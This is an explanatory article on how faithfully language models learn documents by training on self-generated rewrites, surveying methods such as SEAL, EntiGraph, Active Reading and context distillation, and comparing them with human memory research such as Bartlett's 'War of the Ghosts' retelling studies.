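# How faithfully language models learn documents from their own rewrites

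## What happens when a model learns a document from its own rewrites?

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Training adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that store what it has learned. These weights normally stay fixed after release, so the model can't use a manual published last week or a hospital's private records until someone supplies them.

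The simplest way to supply them is to paste the document into the prompt. The model can then use the text while it answers, which researchers call having it in context. This doesn't change the model's weights, as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains. Nothing carries over to the next conversation, and the model has to process the document again for every question. In *Where Should a Document Live*, Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues (2026) put the amount of text processed per question at about 1,000 tokens (pieces of words) for corporate earnings reports and about 11,000 for patient records.

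The alternative is to train the document into the weights. The model can then answer questions closed-book, meaning without the source text in view. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a chosen set of texts. *Continued pretraining* is further training by next-word prediction, usually on a larger body of documents. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, describe continued pretraining as common practice for putting new knowledge into a model before teaching it to answer questions. In both cases, an algorithm compares the model's predictions with the training text and adjusts the weights to make that text more probable. The algorithm doesn't check the text against any other source, so it trains the model on false sentences in the same way as true ones.

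Before a model trains on a document, it already assigns probabilities to possible answers about the document's subject, even for things it has never seen in training. These probabilities are its *prior*. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) treats the prior as implicit knowledge in the weights and elicits, for instance, GPT-4's prior about how long men live.

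Models often learn little from training on a document's original text alone, so developers also train them on restatements such as paraphrases, question-answer pairs and lists of what follows from the document. When a model writes the restatements it is trained on, they are *self-generated rewrites* of the *source text*. MIT News' *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* compares them to the study sheets that students make from a lecture. A study sheet can contain mistakes, and a student who revises from it learns them. *Fidelity* is how far the model's output after training agrees with the source text, without losses, changes or additions. Self-generated rewrites carry a particular risk because the same prior expectations shape both what the model writes and what it learns. If those expectations distort a rewrite, they may also make the distorted version easier to learn.

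### Writing, training, answering

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) give a clear example of the procedure in *Self-Adapting Language Models*. They used short passages from SQuAD, a collection of reading-comprehension questions on Wikipedia text, and Qwen2.5-7B, a mid-sized open model.

1. Writing. The model gets the passage in its prompt with an instruction to list several implications of it. What comes back is a mixture of inferences and plain restatements.
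2. Training. The researchers fine-tune the model on what it wrote, along with the passage itself.
3. Answering. They take the passage away and ask questions about it.

Their system, SEAL, adds a loop that rewards the model for rewrites that lead to more correct answers, but the three steps are the same without it. The loop also doesn't change the choice between fine-tuning and continued pretraining. The team trained on one passage at a time, and also on 200 passages in a single run.

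Rewrites can take forms other than implications. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026), in which one model writes the rewrites and another learns from them, distinguishes rephrasing from reformatting. Rephrasing changes the wording and keeps the meaning. Reformatting turns the content into another kind of text. In one of the paper's examples, a sentence about the American military origins of the Delphi method, a forecasting technique, becomes a question about the method's origin with a short answer.

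### Five ways for a rewrite to fail

The following passage is invented, and so are the lake, the ferry and the newspaper.

> The Halvern ferry charges children less than adults. It runs all winter and stops for the summer. A new pier may shorten the crossing. According to the *Halvern Courier*, the ferry lost money in 2024.

Most readers would have guessed the children's fare. The sailing season is a surprise, since a lake ferry that keeps only one season usually keeps the summer. The pier's effect comes with a hedge, and the loss comes on the word of a named newspaper. Here is a faithful rewrite:

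> Children travel on the Halvern ferry for less than the adult fare. The boat sails through the winter and has no summer service. A new pier might make the trip shorter. The *Halvern Courier* reports that the ferry made a loss in 2024.

Every statement in it is *grounded*, meaning that a reader can point to the words in the source text that support it. Now a bad one:

> The Halvern ferry runs all summer and stops for the winter, when the lake freezes. A new pier will shorten the crossing. The ferry lost money in 2024.

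The rewrite contains all five kinds of failure. It still reads well, and someone who hadn't already read the original would probably find the rewrite more sensible than the original.

The rewrite leaves out the children's fare, which is an *omission*. Omissions matter less when there are many rewrites, because another one may include the missing fact. *Coverage* is the share of the source's facts that appear in at least one rewrite.

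This rewrite swaps the seasons, an error called a *changed fact*. Such an error is harder to fix by adding more rewrites, because if another rewrite has the seasons right, the training data contains two sentences that contradict each other.

The detail about the frozen lake is an *unsupported addition*, a statement that the source neither makes nor implies, though it might be true. Here it also gives a reason for the changed fact. An *implication* is a statement meant to follow from the source, whether or not it does. For example, it follows from the source that the ferry does not sail in midsummer. It does not follow that the lake stays free of ice all winter, though it may seem to, because the ferry could be built to break ice.

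In the pier example, "may" has become "will". This is a *lost qualification*, and real models produce it too. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a radiology report that offered chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for extra empty space behind a patient's breastbone. The model's paraphrase said the disease was the cause. Most models in the study raised the certainty of a text more often than they lowered it.

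The remaining error is the *lost source*. The passage supports only the claim that the *Courier* reported a loss, but the bad rewrite presents the loss as fact. Belem and colleagues count "according to" among the markers of certainty, so losing a source can also mean losing a qualification. The two errors are still worth separating because a reader who knows that a claim is uncertain may not know its source.

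The model can also lose track of the document itself as the source of a fact. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, placed false facts in the prompt of an unmodified Qwen3-8B. When the model went along with one, it almost always named the prompt as the source. A model answering from its weights has no such text in its context to name. The rewrites may not mention the document either, sometimes by design. The question-writing prompts in *Inject, Align, Recover* (2026) forbid phrases such as "according to the text", so that each question makes sense without the document. This is reasonable for closed-book questions, but it removes one link between the fact and its source.

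### Where the error enters

Suppose someone asks the trained model when the Halvern ferry runs, and it wrongly answers "in summer". We cannot tell from the answer alone which step caused the error.

An error may come from the rewriting step, even though the model had the passage in its context. When Belem and colleagues asked five models to paraphrase single sentences reporting scientific findings, between 37.5% and 64% of the paraphrases changed how certain the sentence sounded. The models had nothing to look up and no reason to shorten the sentences. If a rewrite of the ferry passage swaps the seasons, training can work perfectly and still teach the model the wrong seasons.

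Atmakuru and Goyal give some evidence that models retain errors they wrote themselves. They studied reinforcement learning in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering a question, and a right answer earns a reward for everything it wrote, including any false statements. The models' recall of these false statements, measured by multiple-choice questions, rose by 4.83 points on average, compared with 0.17 points for false statements that were not used in training. The models retained statements they had later retracted about as well as the others. These models were not restating documents in order to learn them, so the size of the effect may differ for models that are.

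Training can also fail when the text has no errors. As a baseline, Zweiger and colleagues fine-tuned a model on single passages, word for word, and closed-book accuracy rose only from 32.7% to 33.5%. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) report a more selective failure in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They fine-tuned a Gemini model on sentences about fictional celebrities in which the name came before the description. When given the description and a choice of names, the model almost never chose the right one. It chose correctly nearly every time when the same sentences were in its prompt instead, so the sentences themselves were not the problem.

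The remaining step is answering, since a fact can be in the weights and still not come out when a question calls for it. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) taught a small model the capitals of made-up countries in sentences of the form "The capital of X is Y". The model completed that sentence correctly 99.5% of the time. When the prompt was instead a list entry, a dash followed by "Capital of X:", it was right 0% of the time, and four times as much training did not help. A comparable model that had earlier seen other facts in five formats got 97.7% of the list entries right after identical training on the capitals. The failing model had also stored the capitals, because its accuracy on the list entry rose to 96.3% when the researchers replaced one internal state, just before the answer, with the state the familiar sentence produces.

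Forgetting can look like this too. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained a model on twenty invented facts, one after another. By the end, the model failed every question about some of the early facts. Yet it kept a median of 69% of the log-probability gain that training had given the original statements of those facts. Most of its wrong answers contained material from facts it had learned later.

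Errors that arise in training are harder to distinguish from errors in answering than from errors in the rewrites. Anyone can compare a rewrite with the source text and establish whether an error was there before training began. Nobody can read the weights in that way, and the celebrity result might be partly a failure of retrieval.

### Why only unexpected facts reveal drift

The 32.7% in the SQuAD experiment is the score of a model that had not yet trained on the passages. Part of that score comes from memory, since the passages are from Wikipedia and the model had probably seen much of that material before. But memory can't explain the scores that Rakotonirina and colleagues report for questions about fictional patients. Without access to the records, their model answered 37.5% of five-option questions correctly, where random guessing would get 20%. On four-option questions about stories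 and articles it got 43.6%, against 25% for random guessing. Some options are more likely than others, and a model with a good sense of which answers are likely can pick them without having read the document. The same model got 2.9% on the earnings reports, where the answer is a figure calculated from a company's own accounts.

Guessing distorts a test in a way that simple arithmetic makes clear. Say the model has learned a share *L* of the facts and guesses at the rest, with a chance *g* of being right. Its score is then

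*score = L + (1 − L) × g*

For facts that the model expects, *g* might be 0.9. A model that has learned nothing then scores 90%, and one that has learned half the facts scores 95%. For facts contrary to expectation, *g* is close to zero, so learning can raise the score much more. O'Neill and colleagues designed their invented facts largely to be unexpected; one concerns a metal that melts when cooled. Before training, their model answered 4% of the questions correctly. With the relevant fact in its prompt, it answered 91% correctly. At *g* = 0.04, learning half the facts raises the score from 4% to 52%.

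Drift is even harder to detect by testing a fact that matches the model's prior. If a model's knowledge of the ferry drifts from the source text toward its prior, its answer about children's fares stays the same, because the source and the prior agree that children pay less. The bad rewrite above left out the fares, but a model trained only on that rewrite would still very likely give the right answer.

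Some facts neither match nor contradict what the model expects, because it has no particular view on them. Sutradhar and Roger sort their false facts with this in mind. Some contradict strong knowledge of the world, some are merely plausible, and others concern events dated after the model's training data ends, where there is no prior to overcome. Facts of that last kind can be used to test whether the model learned anything, but not whether its wrong answers drift toward what it expected, because it had no expected answer.

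If a model wrongly says that the ferry runs "in summer", its answer matches what its prior would supply, whereas "only on Tuesdays" would be a different kind of mistake. The model may have learned "in summer" from the rewrites, or it may have learned nothing and given the answer it would have given anyway. Telling these apart requires checking the rewrites and what the model answered before training.

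## How much does a model learn this way, and does it matter who writes the rewrites?

Models learn far more from rewrites than from a document's original wording, though how much more depends on the instructions given to the model that writes them. For example, EntiGraph has a model describe how the people, places and ideas in a text relate to each other. SEAL rewards a model for writing implications that help it answer questions later. Active Reading has the model come up with its own study strategies for each document.

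### Three methods and their scores

In *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2025) set out to teach a model 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens in all. Their method, EntiGraph, first prompts a writer model to list the important people, places, objects and concepts in a text. It then gives the writer model two of these entities, and the writer model retells the text with emphasis on each in turn and discusses how the two interact. EntiGraph repeats this for every pair of entities and for some groups of three. A text with 40 entities has 780 pairs, which helps explain how 1.3 million tokens grew to 455 million.

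GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, wrote these rewrites, rather than Llama 3 8B, the much smaller open model from Meta that trained on them. The test had 4,609 four-option multiple-choice questions, and each named the article and its author so that it made sense without the text. Training on the rewrites raised closed-book accuracy from 39.5% to 56.2%, while training on the original texts lowered it slightly, to 38.2%. Without either kind of training, Llama scored 60.4% when a search system put relevant excerpts into its prompt, so training on the rewrites gave about 80% of the improvement that the excerpts did.

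Each doubling of the synthetic text added roughly the same number of points, up to the full 455 million tokens. Ordinary paraphrases by the same writer gave smaller gains, and the team stopped producing them at 38 million tokens. EntiGraph also worked on harder material, transcripts of technical lectures, where it raised the score on exam questions from 48.3% to 53.9%.

The reward loop in Zweiger and colleagues' SEAL works by trial and error. For each passage, the model writes five different lists of implications. The researchers fine-tune three copies of the model on each list, each with a different random seed, and give every copy a closed-book test on the passage. They keep the list with the best average score. After doing this for 50 passages, they train the model to write more like the best lists, then repeat the process. One round takes 750 small training runs.

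On single passages, adding implications the model wrote itself raised accuracy from 33.5% with the passage alone to 39.7%, and two rounds of reinforcement raised it to 47.0%. Other prompts scored slightly higher without any reinforcement. Asking the model for a long list of implications gave 49.3%, and asking it to rewrite the passage in a few different ways gave 49.4%. Reinforcement improved results with these prompts too, and the rewriting prompt reached 55.6%, the best result in the paper.

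Active Reading leaves more of the choice to the model. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025), the model sees a document and proposes ways to study it, such as putting events on a timeline or explaining a concept by analogy. It then applies each strategy to the document separately, and the results become training text. The researchers tried two ways of prompting the model for strategies. In the general version, they asked it how to learn and remember everything in the document. In the test-specific version, they told it about an upcoming trivia competition, for instance, and had it write questions on every piece of information before proposing strategies.

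The team trained Llama 3.1 8B on about four billion words of each kind of rewrite. SimpleWikiQA is a set of 3,449 questions about obscure facts from Wikipedia. FinanceBench contains questions about companies' financial filings, and the scores below are for those that mostly require finding a piece of information.

| What the model trained on | SimpleWikiQA | FinanceBench |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 7.4% | 3.9% |
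| The original documents, repeated | 15.9% | 18.4% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 43.9% |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 47.9% | 44.2% |
| Active Reading, general prompt | 63.3% | 66.2% |
| Active Reading, test-specific prompt | 66.3% | 61.5% |
| Nothing further, but with the document in the prompt | 65.9% | 84.7% |

Each trained score comes from the best of ten saved versions of the model, which slightly raises the scores for every method, but the gaps between methods are much too large for this to matter. Tailoring the prompt to the kind of test made little difference. The tailored prompt was three points better on one benchmark and nearly five points worse on the other.

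Scores fall as the number of documents grows. SEAL's accuracy was 47.0% on single passages and 43.8% when the model learned 200 passages in one run. When the researchers trained it on passages one after another, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually fell. Lin and colleagues saw a substantial drop when they added rewrites of 4 or 16 times as many Wikipedia articles to the training data. They recovered the lost accuracy by training with larger weight updates and mixing in a lot of ordinary pretraining text. They then used Active Reading to produce a trillion tokens of rewrites from all of Wikipedia, about six million articles. The resulting 8B model scored 23.5% on SimpleQA, the larger set from which SimpleWikiQA comes. That is about three times its starting score and above the 17.1% of Llama's 405B version, but far below 66%.

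### Why restating a text helps

None of these methods gives the learner information beyond the document and whatever the writer already knew, but the variety of the rewrites explains part of the gains. A model trained on only one wording of a fact may fail to use it in another, as with the made-up capitals and the fictional celebrities. Rewrites state the fact from several directions and in several formats, so the model can recall it for more kinds of question.

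Lin and colleagues tested another explanation, that some methods leave out more of the answers. They had a 70B model judge whether the answers to 100 test questions appeared in the rewrites. Synthetic questions and answers contained the most answers, yet a model trained on them scored 18 points lower than one trained on Active Reading text, so missing answers can't explain the gap. Paraphrases of the same document shared a lot of wording, as did question-answer pairs, while Active Reading's texts shared less. This fits the idea that variety helps, but the team compared only a few methods and did not vary variety separately from their other differences.

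A model needs more than new wording to learn well from rewrites. Yang and colleagues measured what share of the short word sequences in the rewrites also appear in the source text. For two-token sequences, the share was 23.4% for EntiGraph and 21.4% for paraphrases. The paraphrases were about as far from the original wording as EntiGraph's texts, but the model learned less from them.

The other part of the answer concerns facts that are far apart in the source. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a simple mathematical model. It represents the source text as a set of entities, with an arrow for each relation the text states between two of them. The learner memorises every relation it trains on and infers nothing.

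Suppose a novel has five entities: Ada, a mill, a fire, a bakery and a mayor. One chapter mentions that Ada owns the mill. A later chapter tells how a fire destroyed the mill, and near the end it turns out that the fire started in the bakery. Nothing connects the mayor to the rest. The graph is

*Ada → mill → fire → bakery*, with the mayor standing alone.

Five entities make 20 ordered pairs. A learner that trains on the novel remembers three of them, or 15%. The writer then picks a random pair, say Ada and the bakery, and looks for the shortest path between them. The path runs through the mill and the fire, so the writer describes how Ada relates to everything along it by saying that a fire that started in the bakery destroyed her mill. The learner gains two pairs, Ada–fire and Ada–bakery, and now knows 25%. If the writer later picks the mill and the bakery, the total reaches six pairs,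 or 30%. The total can't go higher, because no path leads to the mayor and none runs backwards along the arrows.

Some links turn up sooner than others. The writer produces the Ada–fire link if it picks either Ada and the fire or Ada and the bakery, so the chance is 2 in 20 each time. For Ada–bakery and mill–bakery, the chance is only 1 in 20. After *t* picks, the expected share of known pairs is

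*3/20 + 1/20 × (1 − 0.9ᵗ) + 2/20 × (1 − 0.95ᵗ)*

This gives about 22% after ten picks and 29% after fifty. The percentage rises quickly at first and then more slowly, because the links that many paths share appear early and the rest appear gradually.

Yang and colleagues fitted a curve of the same kind to their measured scores, with *x* as the number of synthetic tokens in millions:

*accuracy (%) = 64.5 − 13.8 × 0.9989ˣ − 8.5 × 0.896ˣ − 3.9 × 0.055ˣ*

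The curve fits the data closely and levels off at 64.5%. Its slowest term halves about every 630 million tokens, so much of the predicted improvement lies beyond the 455 million tokens the team tested. The close fit is weak support for the theory, because the formula has seven adjustable numbers and many other processes also start fast and slow down.

The toy model also assumes a perfect writer, which writes nothing when no path connects two entities. EntiGraph's actual prompt instructs the writer to discuss how the two entities interact, with no option to say that they don't. The prompt therefore encourages a writer given Ada and the mayor to make something up, although the team found few outright errors when it manually checked a small sample.

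If the weakness of paraphrases is that they don't link distant facts, they should do better on short texts, where few facts are far apart. The SEAL results fit this. On single passages, prompting for several rewrites scored almost ten points higher than prompting for implications.

### Whose rewrites teach best?

A stronger model might write more accurate and detailed rewrites, but the model being trained writes in a style to which it already assigns high probability, so training has less to adjust apart from the new facts. Two of the papers compare these options directly.

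| Learner and test | Rewrites by the learner's own model | Rewrites by another model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, one SQuAD passage | 39.7%, or 47.0% after reinforcement | 46.3% (GPT-4.1) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 200 SQuAD passages | 41.0%, or 43.8% after reinforcement | 39.4% (GPT-4.1) |
| Llama 8B, SimpleWikiQA | 66.3% | 62.3% (Llama 70B) |
| Llama 70B, SimpleWikiQA | 77.1% | 71.5% (Llama 8B) |

In the SEAL experiments, GPT-4.1's implications were clearly better than those the small model wrote before reinforcement, by 6.6 points on single passages, but they had no advantage in the run with 200 passages. Zweiger and colleagues highlight that SEAL beat GPT-4.1 after reinforcement, but the margin on single passages is only 0.7 points, and with 974 test questions, chance alone moves each score by about 1.6 points. The comparison also favours SEAL, because reinforcement had tuned its writing to this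 kind of test, while GPT-4.1's writing had no such tuning. A different prompt raises the small model's score before reinforcement by ten points, so the result might look quite different if GPT-4.1 had received that prompt too.

Active Reading gives a better case for self-written text. The 8B model learned more from 8B rewrites than from 70B rewrites. This surprised Lin and colleagues, who suggest that a model may learn best from text close to its own level of comprehension, perhaps even from text it wrote itself. The case rests on the 8B learner alone. The 70B model also learned more from 70B rewrites, but that could be because the 70B model is the stronger writer.

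In that comparison, the 70B model scores 75.8% before any training on the documents, which is hard to believe. The 8B model starts at 7.4%, and elsewhere in the same paper Llama's 405B version scores only 17.1% on the full SimpleQA set. The subset is not much easier than the full set, at least for the 8B model, which scores about 7% on both. If the 75.8% were correct, training on the 8B model's rewrites would have made the 70B model worse. The figure might come from a test with the documents in the prompt, or it might be a mistake. Until that is resolved, we can't tell from the table how much the 70B model gained.

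Yang and colleagues also had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a close relative of the learner, write the EntiGraph text instead of GPT-4 Turbo. Scores were lower at every amount of text but rose at the same rate, and at 334 million tokens the trained model still beat GPT-4's closed-book score of 51.3%. Scores rose more slowly when Llama wrote paraphrases instead. These results make it unlikely that the learner was mainly picking up GPT-4's general knowledge.

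The comparisons don't consistently favour one kind of writer. A stronger writer helped with EntiGraph and with SEAL's single passages, but hurt the 8B learner in Active Reading. None of the papers compares a model's own rewrites with those of an unrelated model of equal ability, so we can't separate the effect of authorship from the effect of skill.

A model's own output can also serve as an example of what to avoid. In *PASTA*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) taught Llama 3.1 8B the contents of 128 Japanese entertainment news articles published after its training data ended. GPT-4.1 mini wrote 200 paraphrases and 50 question-answer pairs for each article, and Llama trained on the paraphrases and then on the question-answer pairs. Finally, Llama answered the same questions itself and was trained with direct preference optimisation to make GPT-4.1 mini's answers more probable relative to its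 own.

That last stage targets claims that the model adds to what the document says. One article reported that the singer Fujii Kaze held the top three places on a Thai chart. Before the last stage, the model named the three songs in the right order but added that one had been number one for six weeks in a row, which the article does not say. Afterwards, it gave only the three songs. The method is blunt, though, because it treats every answer from the learner as the worse one, including correct ones.

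Accuracy rose from 2% to a best of 68% over seven rounds. With ten times as many questions and answers, it reached 82% after two rounds. When the researchers left out the last stage, the best result was 46%, and leaving out either of the other stages lowered accuracy even more. Each score is based on only 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little. GPT-4.1 mini also wrote the test questions, from the same short articles. The best run used 500 training questions per article, so many test questions must have closely resembled training questions.

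### The model with the document in view as teacher

There is a more exact way to describe what happens when a model trains on its own rewrites. Call the document *D*. With *D* in its prompt, the model writes a text *y* with probability *p(y | D)*. Without *D*, the model under training gives the same text a probability *q(y)*. Training on many such texts lowers the average of −log *q(y)*, and that average has two parts:

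*average loss = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)*

*H(p)* depends only on how varied the rewrites are, so training can't change it. *KL(p ‖ q)*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far *q* is from *p* and is zero only when the two are identical. Training on self-generated rewrites therefore moves the model's predictions without the document toward its predictions with the document in view. Researchers call this *context distillation* or *self-distillation*. They call the model that sees the document the teacher and the other one the student.

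The student is therefore trained to match the teacher's reading of the document. Suppose that in 95% of its rewrites of the ferry passage from the previous section, the teacher writes that the ferry runs in winter, and in the other 5% it writes summer. A student that learns perfectly will reproduce this split. Its most probable answer is "winter", so occasional slips in the rewrites do little harm. But if the teacher misreads the passage most of the time, the student will confidently give the wrong season, and more rewrites will only make it do so more reliably. Overstating certainty, which Belem and colleagues measured, is an error of this sort because it tends to go in one direction and so doesn't average out.

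The Active Reading scores suggest that how well a model can read a document roughly limits how much it learns from rewrites. The 8B model answered 65.9% of the SimpleWikiQA questions with the document in its prompt, and 66.3% without it after training on rewrites. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct answered 90.6% with the documents in its prompt, so the 8B model seems to have been limited by its reading ability rather than by missing answers. The limit isn't exact, since a model that goes over a document hundreds of times in different ways may learn things it misses in a single reading. Training also doesn't always get close to the limit. On the FinanceBench questions, the trained model scored more than 18 points lower than it did with the document in its prompt.

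Several papers from 2026 build on this idea. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) gives a frozen copy of the model, the teacher, the beginning of a document and has it predict what follows. The student predicts the same continuation without the beginning, and training reduces the difference between the two predictions. The student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which carry more information than one written sentence. If the teacher gives "may" a probability of 70% and "will" 30%, the student trains on both numbers, whereas a single rewrite would contain only one of the two words.

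*GATES* (2026) uses one model as both tutor and student. The tutor answers a question with the document in view, and the student answers without it. The method has no correct answers to train on, so its training signal comes from agreement among the tutor's answers. The student learns from the tutor's full reasoning. Agreement helps filter out random errors, but it is less reliable when the document contradicts what the model learned earlier, because that can lead the tutor to make the same mistake in every answer.

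A student can learn more when its teacher sees a worked answer as well as the document. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) compares teachers that see an article, a worked answer to the question, or both. When the teacher saw both, the student reached 89% on a strict measure of accuracy. It did substantially worse when the teacher saw only the article, and worse still when the teacher saw only the answer. The worked answers, which someone has to provide in practice, show the teacher what to take from the article. This suggests that the student had been limited by how well the model reads the article unaided.

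SEAL trains on the original passage as well as the model's rewrites, so it isn't pure self-distillation. A fact that the model misreads or leaves out can still reach the weights through the passage, though training on the passage alone taught the model very little. The learners in the EntiGraph, SEAL and Active Reading experiments are small models from 2024. Newer and larger models read more accurately, which should give them a better target, but these experiments don't test whether training would bring them as close to it.

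### What the scores leave out

Nearly all of these numbers measure whether a model gives the expected answer to a question that someone chose to ask. The SEAL experiments use about five questions per passage. SEAL's grading instructions allow extra information as long as the answer includes the expected one and doesn't contradict it, so a model that answers correctly and then invents a detail can still get full marks. PASTA's grader is stricter because it compares each answer with the article and rejects factual errors. On EntiGraph's multiple-choice test, a model can't add anything to its answer.

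Yang and colleagues ran one test in which a model's additions affect its score. They trained the EntiGraph model further to follow instructions, then asked it to summarise each article from only the title and the author's name. GPT-4 split each summary into individual claims, checked them against the article, and marked which true claims mattered to the article's main message. The researchers then divided the number of false claims and the number of important true claims by the corresponding numbers for a summary that a person had written with the article at hand.

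When asked for longer summaries, the EntiGraph model produced more important true claims and only slightly more false ones. It made false claims at a similar rate to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which also worked from memory. The model trained on the original texts mostly added false claims. It described "Beach Scene", a science fiction story by Marshall King, as a painting of people enjoying a day at the beach.

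The EntiGraph model's summary of the same story is far better, and Yang and colleagues present it as correct, but it differs from the human summary. It describes "a young boy named Purnie" who discovers that he can stop time and must use this power to save himself and the animals from greedy explorers. In the human summary, Purnie is an animal who already knows that he can stop time and that it is forbidden at his age. The explorers shoot him, and he uses the last of his strength to free them from a pile of fallen logs, then dies.

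These errors all make the story more ordinary. A boy who discovers he has a special power and escapes the villains is a more familiar plot than a dying animal that rescues the people who shot it. Drift toward the prior would produce errors like these, but one example isn't enough to establish a pattern or show where the errors arose. GPT-4 Turbo may have turned Purnie into a boy in the rewrites, or the smaller model may have done so while learning or answering. The team has published the rewrites, so readers could check whether the error appears there.

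None of the three methods would have corrected the mistake. EntiGraph and Active Reading train on whatever the writer produces. Lin and colleagues told the writer of their ordinary paraphrases not to add material, but the prompt that applies an Active Reading strategy has no such rule. SEAL selects among rewrites by test score. *RoDeL* (2026) trains the writer and the student as separate roles, and it too rewards the writer according to how well the student answers questions. With this kind of reward, a list of implications that includes a false sentence scores as well as an accurate list if no question concerns that sentence, and it can score better if the sentence happens to help with the test.

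## What do studies of human memory lead us to expect?

The EntiGraph model's summary of "Beach Scene" turned a dying animal into a boy with a special power. People make similar errors when they retell an unfamiliar story, and psychologists have studied those errors for about a century. Their findings suggest which errors to look for in language models, and the disputes about those findings show how easily a test can mislead. But people and models learn in very different ways, so we can't infer what models do from the findings.

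### Retelling a strange story

The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett ran the best-known experiments during the 1910s and described them in his book *Remembering* (1932). Wagoner (2015), in *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology*, describes the procedure. People in Cambridge read "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American folk tale, twice at their normal speed. About 15 minutes later they wrote down what they remembered, and then did so again after longer and longer intervals, in one case ten years later. Bartlett called this *repeated reproduction*. In his other procedure, *serial reproduction*, each person read the previous person's version and wrote it out from memory for the next.

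In the tale, two young men go to a river to hunt seals. Warriors in a canoe ask them to join a fight upstream. One man says he has no arrows and stays behind. The other goes, is wounded but can't feel it, and realises that his companions are ghosts. He returns home and tells everyone what happened. When the sun rises, something black comes out of his mouth and he dies.

In the retellings, the seal hunt often became a fishing trip and the canoes became boats. The remark about arrows disappeared. Place names changed and then disappeared. Many people took the black thing to be the man's breath, and at least one took it to be his soul. One participant decided that "Ghosts" must be the name of a clan, which made the story easier to understand. The largest changes came in the first retelling, which set the pattern for the later ones.

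The version Bartlett handed out was itself a rewrite. The anthropologist Franz Boas had heard the tale from one of the last speakers of Kathlamet, translated it with the speaker's help and smoothed the English. Bartlett then cut phrases that might have offended British readers. Even a participant who remembered Bartlett's text perfectly would not have reproduced the tale exactly as Boas heard it.

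Bartlett published sample retellings without totals, and for decades nobody replicated his repeated reproduction results. Several researchers whose partial replications failed concluded that replication might not be possible. Bergman and Roediger (1999), in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, followed his procedure closely. They tested people after 15 minutes, again after a week, and as many as they could reach after six months. Over time, the participants forgot more of the story and distorted a growing proportion of the material. At long delays they also added statements of their own.

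Retelling a story doesn't always make memory worse. Other early researchers had found that people recalled more on repeated tests, and *Disparate Effects of Repeated Testing* (Wheeler and Roediger, 1992) traced most of the disagreement to the time between tests. People remembered more from one test to the next when the intervals were short, even with "The War of the Ghosts", but forgot when the intervals were long. Taking several tests soon after reading also greatly improved recall a week later, so early retellings can help preserve a memory.

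*Bartlett revisited* (2014) compares repeated and serial reproduction using lists of words instead of a story. Each list leaves out a word that all the others relate to. For example, a list might contain "bed", "rest" and "dream" but not "sleep", which people often recall anyway. The number of correct words stayed the same when one person recalled a list several times, but fell sharply when the list passed from person to person. People recalled the missing words at a steady rate in both conditions.

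The proportion of false words therefore rose along the chain even though false words didn't become more common. Suppose one person recalls eight words from the list and one false word. The false word makes up 1/9 of the answer, or 11%. If someone further along recalls three correct words and the same false one, its share rises to 1/4, or 25%, only because correct words were forgotten. Koriat and colleagues (2000) distinguish how many items people recover from how well their account fits what happened. A test of drift in models needs both measures, because a model that loses ordinary facts will seem to drift when only its errors remain.

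### Was memory ever supposed to be so unreliable?

Ost and Costall (2002), in *Misremembering Bartlett*, argue that neither Bartlett's experiments nor his theory supports the view that memory is inherently unreliable, though textbooks often credit him with it. Bartlett wrote that remembering is "hardly ever really exact", but he also gave examples of very accurate recall. A Swazi herdsman could quickly give the exact details of cattle sales, and one woman remembered two of the proper names from "The War of the Ghosts" ten years after her first test.

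Bartlett explained both accuracy and error with the *schema*, an organised body of past experience that people use to make sense of something new. On Ost and Costall's reading, the theory predicts that people will change material that doesn't fit their schemas but can be made to fit, and will keep other material more or less intact, including details too disconnected to absorb. Bartlett did notice that people often kept trivial, unconnected details when they copied pictures from memory. But he also found changes in more familiar texts, which the theory doesn't account for.

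Ost and Costall point out that Bartlett's summaries leave out many of the qualifications in the main part of his book. Later writers relied on the summaries and repeated the simpler claim without those qualifications, and it has hardly changed since. This is a good example of serial reproduction outside the laboratory.

### Writing a slanted letter

Bartlett's participants were trying to reproduce the story, whereas a model writing implications or study questions is using the document for another purpose. The closest parallel to this is four experiments in *Biased Retellings of Events Yield Biased Memories* (Tversky and Marsh, 2000). People read a neutral story, wrote something slanted about one of its characters, and later tried to remember the original.

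In the first experiment, 75 Stanford students read a story about a week with two new roommates. Each roommate did nine sociable things, nine annoying things and nine neutral things. One roommate, for instance, spilled red wine on a new white carpet while mixing great drinks for friends. A third of the students then wrote a letter recommending one roommate to a fraternity or sorority, and another third wrote to the housing office to complain about one. The rest wrote down everything they could remember about one roommate. Twenty minutes later, everyone tried to recall the whole story.

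The slanted letters averaged 4.18 judgements that went beyond the story, such as calling a roommate a slob, compared with 0.4 in the neutral retellings. The letter writers later recalled more facts that fit the letter's slant about the roommate they had discussed (4.46 on average) than about the other one (3.87). For facts that didn't fit the slant, the averages were nearly equal, at 4.03 and 3.95. The writers also tended to attribute things the other roommate had done to the one in the letter when those things fit the slant. Both results fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, a probability below 5% of such a result if there were no effect. The effect on correct recall was clear only after letters of complaint.

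Writers rarely confused the roommates in their letters, so most of these mix-ups must have arisen afterwards. Checking the letters against the story would have revealed few of them.

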